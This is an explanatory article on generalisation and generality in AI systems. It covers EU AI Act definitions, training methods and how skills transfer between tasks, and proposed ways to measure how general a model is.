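# Generalisation as an aim of AI policy, and what broad-capability systems change for regulators and developers

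## What generalisation means in AI, and the terms the law uses

In artificial intelligence (AI), generalisation is a trained system's ability to perform well on inputs or tasks that were not in its training. For a long time, the term meant only that a program that had learned from one batch of examples should cope with the next. Developers now train single systems that write, translate, program and answer questions about law or medicine, including tasks they were not specifically trained to do, and some governments support this as a goal. Much of the regulation that applies to these systems was designed for products with a known purpose, a testable task and one responsible maker.

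### Error on cases the system has not seen

A credit scorer is a task-specific system, meaning an AI system built and tested for one defined task. It predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, based on what the lender knows about them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems are made. Developers fit the system to past cases with known outcomes until it reproduces those outcomes. Then they test it on cases held back from training and count how often its predictions match what happened.

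The held-back cases are there because a system can look better on its training data than it is. The usual name for the difference is the generalisation gap, the expected error on new cases minus the error on the training cases. In symbols:

gap = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] − (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(x) is the scorer's prediction for an applicant with file x, and y is what the applicant actually did. The function ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The first term averages over everyone in the population the applicants come from, and the second averages over the n training cases.

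Take an invented lender with records of 50,000 old loans, 15% of which went bad. It trains a scorer on 40,000 of them and holds back 10,000. The scorer is wrong on 8% of the training loans and on 11% of the others, so the estimated gap is 3 percentage points. (It is an estimate, since luck in which loans the lender held back can shift that 11% by about 0.6 of a point either way.)

A scorer with a small gap can still be a poor one. A rule that predicts repayment for everybody has learned nothing, yet its gap is roughly zero because it errs on about 15% of the loans in both piles. The lender should still prefer the scorer with the 3-point gap. A scorer that had memorised the 40,000 files could make no training errors and do terribly on the rest. The lender cares about the error on new cases, and the gap is useful because it measures how far the training figure understates that error.

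European law makes the same split in more detail. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024. Its definitions, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*, separate three kinds of data. Training data are used to fit the system. Validation data help developers adjust the settings that training does not fit, partly to prevent the system from overfitting, as the memoriser does. Testing data are used for an independent check before the product reaches the market. The same article defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, documentation and marketing. These definitions suit a credit scorer, but it is much less clear what "performance" would refer to for a system with no fixed task.

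### New cases, new populations, new tasks

The held-out test measures how well a trained system handles new cases of the same kind as its training data, which is the easiest form of generalisation. Even for these cases, the test covers slightly less than it appears to. For example, a lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, so the applicants it rejected have no recorded outcome and appear in neither the training data nor the test data.

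Performing well on a changed population is harder. The population might change because the lender opens branches abroad or a recession arrives. The error on new cases is still well defined, but the formula now averages over different people, so the lender cannot estimate the error from old loans alone. It has to collect outcomes from the new population or assume that the two populations are alike. Much larger systems have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that general systems tend to do worse when people address them in languages other than English, which are scarcer in the training data.

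The hardest kind of generalisation is to a task the system never trained for. The credit scorer cannot write the letter that explains a refusal, because it takes in a row of figures and puts out a number. A language model can write the letter, although letter-writing was not its training task. Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with self-supervised training, in which developers hide words in a very large body of text and train the model to fill them in. The hidden words serve as the right answers. To do this well on arbitrary sentences, the model has to build an internal representation of words, which it then uses in later tasks. The explanation works whether or not this representation amounts to a grasp of meaning.

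The phrase "never trained for" needs some care. Developers collect training text from across the internet, which must contain a great many refusal letters, so the data very probably included examples even though letter-writing was not the training objective. It is hard to tell from outside how much of a model's breadth is transfer to new work and how much is reuse of work that people have already posted. The formula cannot separate the two, because without a fixed task there is no single error to average.

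Generalisation is easily confused with generality, which is the breadth of distinct tasks that a system can perform competently. A self-driving car has to generalise extremely well, because it will encounter junctions and weather that its training did not include. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-driving cars as narrow systems, because they only drive.

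Generality also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as a general-purpose model because people can adapt models of this type to a variety of tasks. Few people would consider it as general as a chatbot. The report calls the abilities of even the broadest systems "jagged" because these systems excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks.

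### From a model to a system

Today's general systems run on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers train the network instead of writing rules for the task. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the target and adjusts the weights to bring it closer, repeating this a very large number of times.

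Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, and it uses broad data. For a leading model it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round that adapts the model by training it on, for instance, a large collection of radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning at the later stage, rewarding the model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

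A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, including its interface, tools and instructions. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a model. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. The AI Act makes the same distinction. In its answers to questions from companies, the European Commission cites a recital under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Much of what affects safety is in those components. For example, a filter that blocks harmful requests may be part of one product but missing from another built on the same model.

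An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a file store, with little or no human oversight. The Act does not define agents separately. The Commission considers them covered by the existing definitions, since an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with some form of interface.

People compare all of these using benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark tests a general model somewhat as the held-out loans tested the credit scorer. But those loans were a sample of the scorer's actual job, whereas benchmark questions stand in for uses that nobody has listed.

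Wang and colleagues distinguish task-specific from general-purpose AI by how the developer built it. A task-specific system usually has to be rebuilt for a new task, while a working general-purpose model can be fine-tuned. The firm that fine-tunes the model doesn't need to know how the original developer trained it, and the original developer may not know about the fine-tuning or its purpose. General-purpose models are also trained on billions or trillions of examples, rather than thousands or millions, and use roughly a hundred times as much computing on average.

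By this standard, a general model that someone has fine-tuned to make one kind of prediction, such as a credit score, is still a general-purpose model, although the system built on it is task-specific. The system may not be limited to that task in practice, because the model's other abilities may well survive in its weights, and a user who gets round the product's interface may be able to reach them.

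This difference affects which rules regulators can usefully write. Software that makes predictions about people raises much the same concerns in hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening, including fairness, transparency and who is responsible for a bad decision. Lawmakers could therefore write common rules for all three. One general model can serve those fields and also write children's stories, draft contracts and suggest computer code, where the concerns include unsuitable content, leaked client secrets and security holes. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at the model itself will tend to be broad and shallow. Their view is contested, and the case for some model-level rules is strongest where the harm would be severe and hard to reverse.

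### Who is who in the supply chain

A general model usually passes through several organisations before it affects anybody. Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send text to the model and get its output back. A software firm uses the API to build a product that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A supermarket chain buys the product and uses it to decide whom to interview.

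Under the Act, the developer is a provider because it develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market under its own name. The software firm is a downstream provider because it integrates a model into an AI system. The term also covers a firm that builds on its own model, though it is most useful for firms that build on someone else's. The software firm is also the provider of its ranking product. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and for business; private use does not count. The applicants have a good deal at stake but hold none of these roles.

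Recruitment is also a good example legally, because it is one of the areas where the Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, the category with its strictest product duties. The European Commission set out how it interprets that category in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reads them to mean that a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

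The roles describe what a company does, so a company can change role without changing its business. The Commission gives the example of an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the market. That employer is not the model's provider and need not check whether the model complies with the Act. The supermarket's personnel department might instead set up an agent on the same general assistant to sift CVs. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists this among the steps that bring a provider's duties, though the department may think of itself as a customer that has adjusted some settings.

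This seldom comes up with a task-specific system, because the developer and buyer often work on it together and both know what it is for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, changed many of the Act's provisions but not these definitions of the roles.

### Generality as a goal and as a legal trigger

Generality enters policy in two ways. First, companies and governments pursue it as a goal, companies because one model can serve many markets and governments largely for growth and competitiveness. The European Union's GenAI4EU initiative, for example, has committed nearly 700 million euros to developing and using generative AI in strategic sectors. Breadth is not the initiative's stated aim, but the Act's recitals treat large generative models as typical general-purpose models.

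In the second, generality is a property that triggers legal duties. A model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks brings its provider under obligations that the maker of a credit-scoring system does not face. So the same institutions promote generality and regulate it. These aims are compatible, and governments treat medicines and aircraft in much the same way, but a decision about where to draw the legal line is also a decision about something the state is paying for.

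The values of capability, predictability and accountability conflict in these decisions. Broad capability is attractive because one system can do useful work on tasks that nobody had to foresee. Predictability means knowing before release how a system will behave, which gets harder as its possible uses multiply. Accountability means that when a system does harm, an identifiable person or company must answer for it and be able to put it right. This is difficult to arrange when a developer, a software firm and an employer have each shaped the outcome and none of them saw all of it.

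## How developers train one system for many tasks

A general model gets most of its breadth from pretraining. Later training stages make its broad abilities easier to direct and improve its performance on hard problems, but they can also reduce its breadth. Researchers have tested at each stage how well skills transfer to tasks outside the training, and the results differ considerably.

### Predicting the next word

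Most current language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. Its penalty, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Suppose a company report lists loans of 40, bonds of 25 and cash of 10, followed by the word "total". A model that has learned only that a number comes next might give 75 a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6, while a model that can add might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over an enormous body of text, so it strengthens whatever abilities help the model predict the next word. In a company report that is sometimes addition, in a bilingual phrasebook it is translation, and in a computer program it includes keeping track of open brackets.

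Developers train one set of weights to minimise one loss, so they never have to list the skills they want. But they also don't fully control which skills the model learns. Training reinforces a shortcut that lowers the loss just as it would a real skill, and a skill that seldom helps predict the next word gets little training.

Wu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, tested how much variety in the training data matters for a model that forecasts numbers instead of text. Their model, UNICON, learned from records such as river flow, traffic and power grids. They trained several versions with the same design, number of weights and total computing, on anywhere from one to 20 data sources. The versions trained on a single source did very well on that source and poorly elsewhere. As the researchers added sources, forecasts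 improved in fields that the training data did not cover, such as air quality and web traffic. Accuracy on the training sources largely held up, even though each source in the 20-source version got only about a twentieth of the computing. UNICON has 41.6 million weights, far fewer than a chatbot, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots.

UNICON's weights stay fixed when users apply it to a new field. The user supplies a few examples of past readings paired with what came next, and the model applies the same relation to a new case. When Wu and colleagues mismatched the pairs, errors rose on all five datasets they checked, so the model was using the content of the examples. Language models use examples in a prompt the same way, which is one reason they can take on a task without retraining.

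The previous section left open how much of a language model's breadth is transfer and how much is reuse of what people have already written. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) studied this by training a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931, when there was no computer code. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The two models scored similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy.

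They then gave pairs of old-text and web-text models a standard set of short Python programming problems, with a few worked functions in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models solved some, and the number rose slowly with model size. But every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small edit of an example. In one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The web-text models did far better. So a little programming ability transfers from training on general text, but most of it seems to come from training on programs. Even that small transfer may be slightly overstated, because the date filter let some later text through, and the model could give some details of the Second World War.

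### Training on instructions

A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets. If the text is a question, it may well produce more questions, since exam papers list them one after another. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good responses to example instructions.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) recounts two earlier results on fine-tuning. The FLAN project of 2022 showed that fine-tuning a model on many kinds of instruction improved its performance on tasks not included in that training. The later LIMA project described this kind of training as a "format teacher", meaning that the pretrained model already has the knowledge and fine-tuning mostly teaches it the form of the answer.

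Talkie's developers had to do this step without modern chat data. They took instruction pairs from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. Then they had the model practise on invented requests, such as summarising a document, while a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged its answers. Over the practice stage, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts kept out of training. Training also passed on some of the judge's style. An earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training, a format it is unlikely to have learned from Victorian etiquette manuals.

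Fine-tuning a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, fine-tuned a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 5,000 chat conversations, and its score on a set of 500 competition maths problems fell from 71.6% to 46.2%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned two models on 40,000 worked maths solutions. Google's Gemma got worse on all 14 of the tests outside maths. A Qwen model got worse on ten and better on four, perhaps because a larger Qwen model had written the solutions. Both models dropped to zero on two of the tests, which looks more like answering in the wrong form than losing knowledge.

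### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning does not need anyone to write the answers, only a way to check them. In Cheng and colleagues' maths training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 512 problems at every step, or about 1.6 million solutions over 200 steps. A program checked the final answers, and training made the model more likely to write solutions like the successful ones.

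Comparisons of the two methods usually start with an experiment by Chu and colleagues, who trained the same model both ways on two tasks and then tested it with a rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A street-navigation task used compass directions in training and left and right in the test.

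In the text-only version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3% because the model had become fixed on compass directions. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%.

The paper's title claims somewhat more than these results show. A gain of 3.5 points at cards is modest, and the reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already received some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found it needed to produce answers in a stable format. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that for fairly small models, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs can beat reinforcement learning at reasoning.

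### Whether training in one field helps in others

Changing a rule in the same card game is still a mild test of generalisation. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, point out that much of the evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning comes from new cases of a familiar task. They trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in different ones. Yin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues did something similar with maths, code and conversation. The table shows some of their results as percentages of tasks done correctly.

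| Reinforcement learning on | Tested on | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (Qwen, 4 billion weights) | Short programming problems | 58.5 | 82.9 | Yin and colleagues |
| Chat (Qwen, 4 billion) | Competition maths | 71.6 | 79.2 | Yin and colleagues |
| Maths (Qwen, 14 billion) | Harder programming problems | 29.4 | 35.3 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Maths (Qwen, 14 billion) | Following precise instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | Cheng and colleagues |
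| Maths (Qwen, 14 billion) | Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Maths (Gemma, 12 billion) | Calling software tools | 43.3 | 52.6 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Box-pushing puzzle (Llama, 8 billion) | Online shopping | 34.4 | 15.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Online shopping (Llama, 8 billion) | Household chores | 25.8 | 10.8 | Liu and colleagues |

Maths training helps with programming in both Qwen models, and even training on chat helps with maths. Yin and colleagues found gains in nearly every area they tested, but these were mainly maths, science, code and conversation. Cheng and colleagues ran 18 tests and found losses as well, including a fall from 74.0% to 66.3% in the Qwen model's accuracy at deciding which requests to refuse. In the two rows on software tools, training on the same maths problems improved one model's results and worsened the other's, which is hard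 to fit to any simple rule.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. On their account, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model picks each of the strategies it already has. For a new problem, let V be the strategies that would work on it, and S the ones that training favoured on similar problems. In an idealised model, they prove that the chance of picking a working strategy after training is

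P_after(V) = P_before(S and V) / P_before(S)

Suppose a model tackles a certain kind of problem by brute force half the time, by sorting the data 30% of the time and by guesswork 20% of the time. Training favours sorting and guesswork. If only sorting works on a new problem, the chance of picking it rises from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. If only brute force works, the chance falls from 0.5 to zero. The same training has doubled success on one task and wiped it out on another. (In a real model the unfavoured strategy becomes rarer and need not vanish.)

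Before reinforcement learning on maths and code, a Qwen model solved a programming problem about adding up the differences between many numbers in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in one case by sorting the numbers first. After the training it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. On a different problem, about switching lamps on, the same training took it from no successes to 74. Across 240 questions, maths training reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About one answer in eight used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, but the original model might have used some of those strategies if given more attempts.

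How much reinforcement learning in one field improves a model's performance in others depends on the field. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models separately in each of six fields. Training on questions about tables of data raised accuracy at simulating what a program does by 14.6 percentage points, while training on maths raised it by only 5.0. Maths was among the fields that helped the others least, although developers rely on it most for this stage of training. Yang and colleagues think the likely reason is that pretraining has already saturated these models with maths and code.

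Training on an even mixture of all six fields beat training on any single field on every target. The mixture drew on six pools of 1,000 questions and each single field drew on only one pool, so part of the mixture's lead may reflect more training. Still, the finding fits with UNICON's results, and it explains why developers now build large collections of varied training tasks.

Models seem to need separate training for conversation. Yin and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred their model's replies to a reference model's. Training on maths problems with an automatic check raised this win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on chat prompts with a reward model, a second network that scores replies by predicting human preferences, brought it to 61.2% with almost no loss in maths performance. A developer therefore cannot tell from gains in one field how the model's other abilities have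 changed, and has to test each of them.

### Tools, longer reasoning and teams of agents

A model can do more kinds of work if it can run code, search the web or operate other software. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a Qwen model of 7 billion weights to run code while solving maths problems, then tested it on physics, biology, business and philosophy. In the new fields, as in maths, the model used its tools over more rounds, wrote shorter answers and performed better.

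Full agents have a harder time, as the last two rows of the table suggest. Liu and colleagues found that as agents got better at the environment they trained in, their scores in others usually fell. A simple change reduced this loss: adding irrelevant text to what the agent reads in training, such as a monitor showing a random shopping page in a household scene. With the added text, the agent trained on the box puzzle scored 24.8% at shopping instead of 15.0%. This was still well below its starting score of 34.4%, so the added text reduced forgetting but did not create new skill. Having the agent reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments.

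Supervised fine-tuning beforehand also reduced forgetting on shopping, which it included, but not on the box puzzle, which it left out. Training on the box puzzle lowered the agent's shopping score by about 11%, compared with 56% without the fine-tuning. But after training on shopping, the agent's box puzzle score fell by 36%, while the score of an agent without the fine-tuning rose slightly.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a better result on a related task. Its developers trained a model to predict how a computer environment responds to an action, for instance what a terminal prints after a command. They used only terminal data in the reinforcement learning stage. Scores rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals, and also from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering, 20.2 to 32.0 on search and 53.5 to 58.5 on calls to other tools. Predicting what an environment will do may well transfer more easily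 than acting in it, since many environments handle errors and changes of state in similar ways.

Developers can also use more computing power when running the model, by letting it write out a longer chain of reasoning or make many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)^N. At r = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Cheng and colleagues' untrained Qwen model solved 15.7% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with a single attempt at each, and 90% at least once in 1,024 attempts.

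Generating many answers only helps if something can pick out the right one. On a multiple-choice science test, a model given many attempts reached 100%, but blind guessing would too with that many attempts. Answers in maths and programming are easy to check, so these fields gain from extra computing when the model is used as well as from reinforcement learning in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much recent progress in maths, software engineering and science to these two methods. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes from that report that rules tied to a single quantity, such as the scale of training, will probably be incomplete.

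Agents can also work in teams, including with models of a different type. Wu and colleagues had language-model agents design a procedure that uses UNICON to forecast traffic to Wikipedia's mathematics pages. The procedure runs UNICON several times, each time with different past examples, such as days with similar traffic or the same day of the week. It treats disagreement between the forecasts as a sign of uncertainty and uses it to decide how far to adjust the first one. With this procedure and no change to its weights, UNICON beat the best specialist model for that dataset, even though it had never trained on data from that field.

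### General and specialist systems

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly exam of six problems for school students, provides the best-documented comparison of general and specialist systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which worked in formal languages that let a computer check each step of a proof. They solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). The systems needed two to three days, while students get nine hours.

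A year later Google and OpenAI each earned gold by solving five problems. South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* reports that they used general-purpose reasoning models that worked in ordinary language. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that in July 2026 language models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored the full 42 marks under the Olympiad's official grading, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. Four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, scored 42 in a test by the investor Deedy Das, who wrote that AI had moved "well past IMO math".

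General methods therefore overtook the specialist systems of 2024 within a year. OpenAI said its 2025 model had no specific training on Olympiad tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. But Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes a three-person team at the company that had bet, a few months earlier, on using the competition's problems to train a model to reason for hours. Both accounts can be true, since a team can aim a general method at one contest.

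The specialist systems' work was also easier to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, whereas OpenAI needed three former Olympiad winners to grade its model's prose proofs.

Specialised systems remain more competitive where the training data isn't text. AlphaFold 3 learned from molecular structures, and the leading weather-forecasting neural networks learn from decades of atmospheric records. Ordinary web text is a poor substitute for either. These fields also have a fixed target that developers can measure precisely, which suits a system built for one task.

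UNICON's developers compared it with a leading specialist system on each of nine datasets. With its weights fixed and no help from agents, it came close to the specialists overall and matched the one for Wikipedia traffic. On rivers in Central Europe, UNICON was better at low flows and at medium range, while the specialist was better at the shortest range and when rivers were high. A flood-warning service would therefore probably still choose the specialist, whatever the average scores. The two can also be combined, since a general agent can call a specialist system as a tool.

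### Why one model for many tasks pays

Training a large model is a fixed cost, which its developer can spread over every use. In an invented example, a general model costs $300 million to train and $100,000 to adapt to each new task, while a specialist model costs $2 million per task. For ten tasks, the general model costs $301 million and the specialist models cost $20 million. The costs are equal at about 158 tasks. At 1,000 tasks, the general model costs $400 million and the specialist models cost $2 billion. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that one producer can make different things together for less than it would cost to make them separately.

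Running costs, however, favour the specialist, because a large general model needs more computing for each answer. If each use costs half a cent with the general model and a hundredth of a cent with the specialist, the savings cover the specialist's extra $1.9 million after about 390 million uses. A card network that screens every payment for fraud would reach that number quickly, but a lender that wants help with refusal letters never would.

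The comparison also leaves out tasks for which nobody would build a specialised system. A task worth $500,000 a year to the people who do it might not justify a $2 million system, but it easily justifies a $100,000 adaptation of a general model. Often the user adapts the model for free by typing a request.

Usage data suggest that people use chatbots for a great many tasks, though some are much more common than others. *Clio* (2024), an early study named after Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations without exposing individual users, sorted the tasks people brought to the company's chatbot into thousands of clusters. Writing, research and education each made up 6% to 10% of use. Coding accounted for 15% to 25% of conversations, both in that study and in two public collections from other chatbots.

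Later studies have needed long lists of categories to cover the range of uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, separates work, coursework and personal use and sorts conversations into 24 topics, with writing especially prominent at work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classifies work conversations with O\*NET, a catalogue of work activities covering the whole labour market. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) includes a category for household tasks that people could otherwise pay someone to do, few of which would ever have had their own software.

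## How generality is measured

Usage studies show what people ask chatbots to do, which depends on the users as much as on the models. A regulator deciding whether a model has the "significant generality" that the AI Act requires needs a measure of the model itself. Counting the tasks it can do doesn't work, because the total depends on how finely someone divides them. Translating from French and translating from German could be one task or two. Laws have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is only loosely tied to what a model can do. Researchers have proposed more direct measures, which differ mainly in the tests they use and how they combine the results.

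### Testing four separate abilities

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, wrote a proposal for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It is outside advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position. They start from a list of 14 abilities that earlier researchers adapted from psychological theories of human intelligence, including memory, planning, navigation and visual processing. They keep four that they consider the minimum for a general-purpose model:

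- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They accept that other selections would be defensible. For example, the longer list includes skill at moving objects, but a model can do most office work without it.

They recommend scoring a model on each ability with a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. For each question, a language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability the question demands. To measure how well a model handles level 3 reasoning, for example, evaluators take the questions that demand it, exclude any that demand more than level 3 of another ability, and calculate the share the model answers correctly. Without this exclusion, a model might fail a reasoning question because it misread a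 difficult passage. The model's reasoning ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

The ratings can also predict a model's results on questions it has not yet attempted. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, a predictor based on the ratings typically identifies which is which at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A level of 3 or 4 means little by itself, so Burden and colleagues propose tying the scale to human performance. About one person in 1,000 would be able to answer a level 3 question. Setting the lower levels this way takes only a few dozen people per question, but confirming directly that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would take roughly 100,000 participants. For the hardest questions, they propose extrapolating from easier ones or recruiting experts.

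Researchers would also have to decide which people to compare models with, since a physics question is much easier for graduates than for the general public. Existing data are not much help. Burden and colleagues illustrate the idea with human results from an earlier benchmark, ReliabilityBench. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that those results came from 189 residents of the United States and Britain and include no individual records, so researchers cannot sort them by education or age. Burden and colleagues publish their model scores on ADeLe's own scale, without the human calibration.

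### Averages and thresholds

A regulator then has to combine four scores into one verdict. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on three abilities and 0.1 on the fourth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) | 0.52 | Yes, narrowly |
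| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) | 0.30 | No |
| At least three abilities reach 0.5 | Three do | | Yes |
| All four abilities reach 0.5 | Three do | | No |

The arithmetic mean lets strong abilities make up for a weak one, while the harmonic mean falls sharply if any one ability is weak. Which is better depends on the label's purpose. The harmonic mean is more accurate if the label is meant to show buyers that a model is competent across the board. But the Act uses the label to impose duties, and a developer could escape them under a harmonic mean by making its model bad at one thing.

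The choice of average hardly mattered for the 15 models that Burden and colleagues analysed. The arithmetic and harmonic means never differed by more than 0.14, while the models' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 5.3. However, all 15 were language models with fairly even abilities, unlike the lopsided model in the table.

The threshold mattered much more. Going by Burden and colleagues' published averages, eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only OpenAI's o1 at 4.5. They think 4.0 matches what users intuitively regard as general-purpose and give OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, but its average in their table is 3.90, so it would just miss. Size is a poor guide to these scores when the training methods differ. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores 4.13, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with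 405 billion weights, scores 3.73.

Burden and colleagues leave regulators to set the threshold, but suggest that a model might need to pass on three of the four abilities and that regulators should review the threshold regularly. They also want regulators to decide in advance which tools a model may use during the test, since a calculator or web search can change the result.

Their procedure first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. That would probably rule out AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as general-purpose because people can adapt such models. The two definitions differ on whether generality includes capabilities a model could gain through more training.

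### One score from a few benchmarks

The Act has a further category for the most capable general models, those with systemic risk. A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), also written for the Joint Research Centre, suggests identifying such models with principal component analysis.

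This technique treats each model as a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, called the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, that direction runs roughly from "worse at everything" to "better at everything". A model's position along it is then a general score:

score = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

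Here xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average of all the models' results, sᵢ is the spread of those results, and pᵢ is the benchmark's weight in the analysis. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread keeps a benchmark from dominating just because its scores vary more.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has very hard science questions, MATH level 5 has difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. With results written as fractions, the formula became:

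score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o was the illustrative reference model, so any model scoring at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. It got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks, for a score of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that score, and Mistral Large missed it by 0.05. The choice of reference model largely determines which companies are covered. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the choice of GPT-4o arbitrary, and thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

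The four benchmarks count almost equally after the formula adjusts for their different spreads, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that averages the results. In both versions, strong results can make up for weak ones. A model with 90% on the first three benchmarks and 10% on programming would still score 2.30 and rank fourth on their list. The method measures overall capability, so a high score is weak evidence of breadth.

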